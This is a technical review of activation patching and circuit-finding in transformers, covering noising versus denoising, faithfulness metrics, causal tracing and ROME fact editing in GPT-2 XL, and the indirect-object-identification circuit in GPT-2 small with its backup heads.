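# Activation Patching and Whether Attribution Methods Find the Right Circuit

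## The basic ideas of circuits, patching and faithfulness

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites some of its internal values (its activations) with values saved from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies models' internal computations. The usual goal is to find a circuit, which is a subset of the model's parts and connections that the researcher believes produces the behaviour. Patching is one of a family of attribution methods, which score each part of a model by its contribution to an output. Researchers still disagree about how to tell whether the high-scoring parts make up the circuit that the model actually uses.

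### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that initially represents the token. Each layer then adds to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

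Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and copies a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current one. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately and pass its vector through a wide row of simple nonlinear units, the neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and a favourite subject of early circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP layer each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer $L$ as

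$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and each further term is the output of one layer's attention heads or of its MLP layer. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) At the end, a last matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities.

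The attention term splits further into one output per head. Textbooks describe an attention layer as stacking the results of its heads into one long vector and multiplying that by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the matrix can be cut into blocks, one per head, so the layer's output equals the sum of separate head outputs. At any position, the final stream of GPT-2 small is therefore a sum of 157 vectors: the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

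This is the main reason heads and MLP layers became the default units of a circuit. The architecture already defines them, so researchers don't have to choose how to divide the model, and they can replace one term in the sum with another. The alternatives are less convenient. The coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match and get the same model. MLP neurons do have fixed axes, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Still, the convenience of heads and layers comes from how engineers wrote the network down, and isn't evidence that the model's computations are divided the same way.

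Although the components' outputs add up in the residual stream, their effects on the final answer generally don't. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that if a researcher adds a vector to the stream halfway through the model, every later component receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly.

### One patching experiment, in both directions

The standard teaching example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Charlie". No name is repeated, so nothing favours Mary over John. The measure is the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Wang and colleagues found that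 it averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small on clean IOI prompts.

The researcher first runs the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and caches the output of every component at every position. The prompts need the same number of tokens so that positions correspond. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted prompt again, replacing one head's output with its cached clean output. The model recomputes everything downstream, so later heads and MLP layers read a residual stream in which one term has changed. The researcher records the new logit difference, then does the reverse, putting the head's corrupted output into a clean run. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

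| Run | Source of the head's output | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, untouched | clean | 3.5 |
| Corrupted prompt, untouched | corrupted | −0.5 |
| Corrupted prompt, patched (denoising) | clean | 0.5 |
| Clean prompt, patched (noising) | corrupted | 2.9 |

To compare results across prompts, researchers divide each patch's effect by the gap between the untouched runs, here 3.5 − (−0.5) = 4.0. Denoising restored (0.5 + 0.5) / 4.0, or 25% of the gap, and noising destroyed (3.5 − 2.9) / 4.0, or 15%. A full experiment averages these percentages over many prompt pairs for every head. This takes a lot of compute in large models, which is why gradient estimates are appealing.

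If the head's contribution reached the output by simple addition, the two percentages would be equal. They differ when the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. For example, another head may make up for part of the lost effect in the clean run. Such interactions mattered a good deal in the IOI circuit.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the asymmetry between noising and denoising with logic gates. If a component C gives the right result only when A and B are both intact, noising A alone breaks C, but denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, noising A alone has no effect because B still suffices, but denoising A alone fully restores the result. So when components are patched one at a time, noising can miss redundant components, and denoising can miss components that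 only work together. Noising is usually said to test whether a component is necessary, and denoising whether it is sufficient, in each case relative to the run being patched.

Denoising can also miss components that a circuit needs. In one of their hypothetical circuits, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising that neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps. Denoising only the head or only the word "Peace" doesn't restore it, so each looks useless. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit where the necessary information has come together, but not the components that brought it there.

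Results also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, since patching can only trace what differs between the two inputs. For example, the corrupted prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" has the answer "John", which is in the same position as "Mary", the answer to the clean prompt. Patching between these prompts finds components that carry the answer's name but misses those that carry its position. It also misses components that register that the next word should be a name, because this is true of both prompts.

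Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the logit difference because it is close to linear in the residual stream and is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. Probability is a less consistent measure, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead. Suppose the corrupted prompt strongly favours "John", with a difference of −3.5. A patch that merely disrupts the model and makes the two logits equal brings the difference to 0, which counts as restoring half the gap. Looking at the two logits separately helps to expose this mistake.

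The procedure comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models to study gender bias, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. In one example, the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that"; after "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. The indirect effect of a component is the change in the he-to-she ratio when the prompt still has "nurse" but that one component takes the value it has on "man". This operation is now called noising or denoising. On one set of test sentences,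 changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Results like this make a search for small circuits look worthwhile. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used the same operation, which it calls an interchange intervention, for the stricter purpose of testing whether a particular place in a network holds a particular intermediate result.

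### Nodes, edges and ablation

A transformer's computation forms a graph whose nodes are the model's components. An edge runs from one component to a later one that can take its output as input. Because all components share one residual stream, almost every component has an edge to every later one. A circuit is a subgraph containing some of the nodes and, in finer-grained definitions, only some of the edges between them.

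Ordinary patching changes what a head sends to everything downstream, whereas path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what it sends to a chosen receiver. Path patching can therefore show whether head A affects the output only through head B, or affects it directly while B only amplifies or dampens the signal. These two cases look alike when whole components are patched.

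Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. The input reaches the output by four paths, and one can write the network with a separate copy of the input for each:

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Setting only $x_3$ to a different input tests whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ computed. One application of the method tested a well-known account of induction heads, which continue repeated text (after "A B … A" they predict "B"). In a small two-layer model, the paths in that account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths on which the heads read the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%.

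To test a whole circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it, which they can do in several ways. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another prompt. Noising is resampling ablation applied to one component. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) favour resampling in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because each component then takes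 only values that it really produces on some input. The combination of values across components may still never occur in normal use.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit is left running. Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $C$ the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with all components ablated. With invented values of 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.7 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.2 / 4.0, or 0.8. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than nothing, and 1 that it matches the full model's logit difference.

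Faithfulness, $f$, can exceed 1 because some attention heads make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that omits them will outperform the full model. Whether that is a success depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with a task and for finding all the parts that affect it, including harmful ones. They propose a measure for each goal. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) serves the first and averages $f$ over circuits of many sizes, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) serves the second and averages $|1 - f|$, so 0 is best.

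A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to perform the task. Either one alone is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, removing $K$ from $C$ should leave about the same performance as removing $K$ from the full model $N$, so that $|m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)|$ is small. If $C$ is one of the parallel sub-circuits and $K$ is all of $C$, the test fails because the full model can still use the other sub-circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so in practice researchers sample them.

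Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ makes a large difference: $|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$ is high. Removing $K$ first is necessary because components can be redundant. When two parallel sub-circuits do the same job, removing part of one changes nothing until the other is gone.

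### What a circuit claim can mean

Papers on circuits move between three claims that need different evidence:

- Effect: changing this component changes the output.
- Reproduction: this circuit, with the rest of the model ablated, behaves like the full model on these prompts.
- Description: this circuit is the computation that the intact model performs when nobody interferes with it.

A high patching score is evidence that a component affects the behaviour, but the top-scoring components may not reproduce the behaviour together. If either of two heads is enough to produce it, noising each one separately gives both a score near zero, and a circuit built from the highest scores would leave out both and fail. A score also doesn't show what a component does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localisation as finding which parts matter for a behaviour, and set aside what those parts compute.

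Describing how a model computes its output is harder than reproducing that output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a toy example to show that the difficulty is logical as well as a matter of measurement. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the same input bit, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. With B ablated to zero, A alone gives the right output every time, and the reverse is also true. Both one-node circuits are therefore fully faithful, and neither can be any smaller. The model uses both nodes, but because they are interchangeable, no score on ordinary inputs could choose between the two circuits. Requiring a circuit to predict the results of interventions as well does separate the candidates. Forcing A to 1 makes the model output 1 whatever the input, and a circuit that contains only B gets this wrong.

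Real models show a related problem. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the remaining components. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, scored each for faithfulness, and checked on fresh prompts how often each gave the intact model's answer. Among circuits from four automated search methods, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed less often with the intact model in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The rate also varied widely with the type of ablation. On a task where the model completes a span of years with a later year, using circuits made by swapping parts in and out of a published one, the rate was 4.4% under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent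 cases.

The agreement test itself resampled the rest of the model, so the study compares two behavioural scores. Some of the jump under zero ablation must come from scoring a circuit under one kind of ablation and testing it under another. The study is good evidence that faithfulness can be an unreliable guide even to whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Its evidence on whether faithful circuits describe how the model works is indirect.

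The position paper *Position* (2026) argues that researchers use faithfulness or completeness scores to support causal claims without stating the assumptions under which those scores would establish a cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), also a position paper, lists the gaps between evidence and claims, including treating "a circuit that works" as "the circuit" and generalising from the tested prompts to all prompts.

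The interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues come closer to testing a description, because they require a hypothesis about content. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that one location in a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3, but replaces that location's value with its value from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the same must hold for every other pair of inputs. A patching score would show only that the location affects the output. However, the researcher has to propose the algorithm first and then search for places in the network that might match its variables. In Geiger and colleagues' case study, a language model that was 88% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another matched the proposed algorithm only in part.

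## Patching to locate facts, and whether the location predicts edits

Some of the best-known early patching research was about where a language model stores facts, such as the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a form of denoising they called causal tracing to study GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used the results to choose which weights to rewrite when changing a fact. A year later, other researchers found that tracing a fact to a layer is almost no help in predicting how well an edit to that layer will work.

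### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing differs from the denoising experiment in the previous section mainly in how it corrupts the prompt. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researcher leaves the words alone and adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The researcher then restores the residual stream at one layer and one token position to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it recovers for the right answer $o$:

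$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt recovered much of the loss, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. Surprisingly, so did restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. A single restored state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed.

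A state in the residual stream includes the output of every earlier layer, so Meng and colleagues next restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at once. At the last subject token, the MLP windows recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention windows 1.6. They also restored states in the stream while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. The low-layer states therefore seem to matter because later MLP layers process them.

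The researchers inferred from this that middle MLP layers work like a lookup table. The layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. The researchers also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. Some facts did not fit the pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

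To test the account, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that maps a key vector $k$, standing for the subject, to a value vector $v$, standing for what the model recalls about it. To install a new fact, ROME changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

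Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by the subject's key $k_*$ now gives exactly the new value $v_*$. ROME finds $v_*$ by gradient descent, searching for an MLP output that makes the whole model give the new answer. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary and helps limit damage to other memories.

After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it still preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best when made at the last subject token and at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

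### Noise, metrics and windows

The tracing peak depends heavily on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They swapped in another subject with the same number of tokens instead of adding noise, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". The MLP peak around layer 16 barely stood out with the swap, and was two to five times as high with noise. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the swap gave the sharper peak.

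The choice of metric changed which tokens looked important. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects across layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The special role of the last subject token is clear when measured by probability but weak when measured by logit difference, and it disappears with noise. Another drawback of probability is that it can't fall below zero, so if the corruption has already made the right answer very unlikely, patching can't reveal components that push it down further.

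Restoring several layers together also raised the peak. In Zhang and Nanda's comparison, windows of three, five and ten MLP layers had peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as those from summing the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, and restoring all of them also stops corrupted information from re-entering partway through. A peak "at layer 17" from a ten-layer window therefore measures the effect of restoring all ten layers.

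More seriously, noise can put the model into states that it never reaches on real text. During training, the first layer receives only the embeddings of actual tokens. A noised embedding matches no token, and its effects on the first layers carry into the later ones. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" removes the same information but leaves an ordinary sentence.

Zhang and Nanda found signs of such disruption in the IOI task, where some attention heads copy a name into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Adding noise to the repeated name split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Replacing it with the other name kept the normal pattern but reversed the names' roles. Restoring the heads that normally steer this attention recovered the full logit difference after a replacement, but only about half after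 noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss results obtained with noise, but they recommend token replacement and logit difference wherever the task allows.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) measures the logit difference between the true answer and a false one, but other recent tracing studies still corrupt the input with noise and measure the answer's probability.

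### Tracing scores and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the MLP layers with a five-layer window. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine of the model's 28 layers. Their measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible gain in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

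$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should also be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. In a regression across all facts and layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

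ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so the edits left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But the finding doesn't depend on these high scores, since it also held for paraphrased prompts, side effects on similar subjects, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when they designed the edit to resemble it, by training the model to give the right answer on a noised prompt. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

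The conflict with Meng and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they averaged over many facts, and on average tracing peaks roughly where edits generalise well. Hase and colleagues found many individual facts that peaked at layers 1–3 or 16–20 of GPT-J, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. Edits in the usual range still worked for those facts.

### What a traced location is evidence of

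Tracing changes activations, while editing changes weights. A strong tracing effect means that a state carries enough information about the fact to help restore the answer. It doesn't show that the weights of that layer put the information there, or that changing them is the best way to change the answer. Denoising favours states that already contain the results of earlier steps, as with "Nobel" and "Peace" in the previous section.

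An edit can succeed without changing the place where the model originally stored the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because ROME searches for an MLP output that makes the complete model give the new answer. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right inputs and freely reordering a transformer's layers harms it.

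More recent evidence suggests that ROME-style edits override the old fact, mostly by blocking its retrieval, and leave the fact itself in the weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a single sparse mask on a model's weights that reversed over 70% of edits it had not been fitted to. The mask worked mainly by removing excessive attention that the edits had caused, and it left in place MLP pathways that still encoded the original facts. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate of edits from 98% to 38%.

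Hase and colleagues defend tracing as a way to study where information travels during a run. Tracing drew attention to the MLP layers at the last subject token, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. Their result is evidence against using a trace to choose which layer to edit, but not against the claim that tracing shows where information travels. The objections about noise and metrics still apply to that claim.

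If tracing and editing measure different things, however, a successful edit is no longer good evidence that a trace found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how misleading such evidence can be. It re-examines an earlier claim that 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads control truthfulness. The earlier researchers had found these heads with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, rather than by patching. A standard intervention seemed to strongly support the claim, because it made answers more truthful when applied to those 16 heads and did little at random ones. When Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention for each set of heads, however, random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on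 their own.

The same reasoning weakens the original case that middle MLP layers store facts. ROME's successful edits to those layers show that they can hold a new fact. To show that they held the original fact, researchers would also need edits elsewhere to fail, but in GPT-J most edits elsewhere succeeded.

### Localisation and editing in 2025 and 2026

The broad pattern that Meng and colleagues found also appears in newer models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found the same site, though weaker and more spread out, in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced region but didn't match it exactly, so they chose their layers by trying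 edits directly. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used a gradient estimate of patching and reports a similar early site in the language models it tested.

Tracing is less stable for individual facts. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located "Paris" at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they suggest one reason a trace of a single prompt is a poor guide to editing, since an edit should hold for every wording.

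Choosing a layer separately for each fact may also bring little benefit. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited every layer of three models and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. For GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built, editing the best single layer gave 98.7% accuracy on the edited prompts, while editing the best layer for each fact gave 100%. The best single layer for GPT-2 XL was between 15 and 19 on all five datasets, close to the original tracing peak. It varied much more in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

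Datta and colleagues also found that averaged tracing picked better layers than chance, but that their gradient method usually did better. It computes how changing a layer's weights would affect the loss on the old answer and on the new one, and favours layers where these two gradients are large and aligned. It therefore scores the weights that the edit will change. On WikiBio, a harder dataset, accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 68.9% with the layer chosen by tracing, 74.8% with the gradient method and 82.6% with the best single layer.

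Many editing researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) does so for six models and reports that instruction tuning moved the peak tracing effect in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tracing effects in GPT-J peaked at layers 2–4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and at layers 13–15 for worked instances, and it edits the two ranges separately. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), however, calls the tracing step "hard to justify on its own terms" in light of Hase and colleagues' result.

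Another response is to localise facts differently. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that tracing and gradient-based patching selected more of the weights that extract a fact for output than of the weights that look it up, which made edits less robust. This is consistent with the idea that denoising favours places where the model has already assembled the answer. The paper instead identifies the lookup mechanism first and edits that. If this works reliably, Hase and colleagues' finding is a limit of tracing, not of localisation in general.

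*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined unlearning methods, which aim to remove knowledge from a model, that restrict weight changes to selected regions. According to *LACUNA* (2026), the results show that successful unlearning doesn't causally depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. *LACUNA* also points out that agreement between two attribution methods doesn't show that either is right. It instead provides test models in which the researchers fix where the knowledge will go before the model trains on it.

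## The name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is the most common benchmark for methods that locate circuits. Wang and colleagues found it by hand in 2022 and assigned roles to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. They also found that when they removed some heads, others compensated. A head's score therefore depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and a 2026 analysis of the same circuit measured the size of this effect.

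### Working backwards from the output

GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences. A simple procedure correctly completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to": find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit carries out roughly these steps.

Wang et al. started at the logits and used path patching to find the heads that affect them directly. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced that head's output with its output on a sentence that had the same structure but three unrelated names, and so contained no information about the answer. They held every other head's output at its normal value and let the MLP layers recompute. Because the other heads' outputs were fixed, any change in the logit difference came from the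 chosen head's own path to the output.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Replacing the output of L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while replacing that of L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from 0.)

The researchers called the three helpful heads name movers. At the final word "to", these heads attend mostly to "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the vector for each of a set of names through each head's weights. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to names but lower their logits, so the researchers called them negative name movers.

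Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention is computed by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, so they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. They recorded the query that a name mover would compute if only that path had changed, then inserted it into a normal run and let everything after it recompute. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out, and patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

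S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on which name is repeated and where it first occurred. To separate the effects of name and position, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Reversing the position information lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name information lowered it only to 1.77. The circuit therefore relies largely on position.

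Another round of path patching, into the vectors that S-inhibition heads copy, identified heads active at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John" ("went"), which they can find because previous-token heads have already recorded there that the previous word was "John". Induction heads usually help to predict the next word of a repeated sequence, but here their output serves as a position signal, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

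| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Signal at the second "John" where the first one was |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Give the same signal by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry the signal to "to" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
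| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Affect the output more when the name movers are missing |

The circuit contains no MLP layers because the researchers left all of them running, but the model does need them. Knocking out the first MLP layer makes the logit difference negative, and knocking out all the later ones together brings it to −1.1. The circuit describes how information about names moves between positions, but not how the MLP layers process it.

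### How the circuit did on its own tests

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from its usual 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

The completeness results were mixed. The test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the resulting logit differences. For random sets of heads, and for whole groups such as the name movers, the two stayed close. The researchers then searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time, and found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

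They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the less clear-cut early heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, which made it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But it did much worse when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. If they had selected circuits by faithfulness alone, they would have chosen the less complete one.

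Knowing the circuit also helped the researchers predict a mistake the model would make. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt made the model rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the added sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

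### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching, they found that other heads were now raising the logit of "Mary". They added the eight with the largest direct effects to the circuit, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of these behave much like name movers in the intact model. The negative heads also opposed the right answer less than before, and L10H7 had begun to support it.

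*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains the change in the negative heads. Across ordinary text, L10H7 mainly lowers the logit of any token that earlier layers are about to copy from the context. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and L10H7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head has less to suppress. This mechanism accounted for 39% of the compensation in the IOI task. Backup heads respond differently, attending more to a name when the name movers are no longer there to copy it.

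In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation similar to GPT-2 small's backup behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the answer's logit itself, with its total effect, which is how much the logit changes once later layers have responded to the ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also damages the inputs to later layers.

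When researchers ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top answer's logit. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. Together these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

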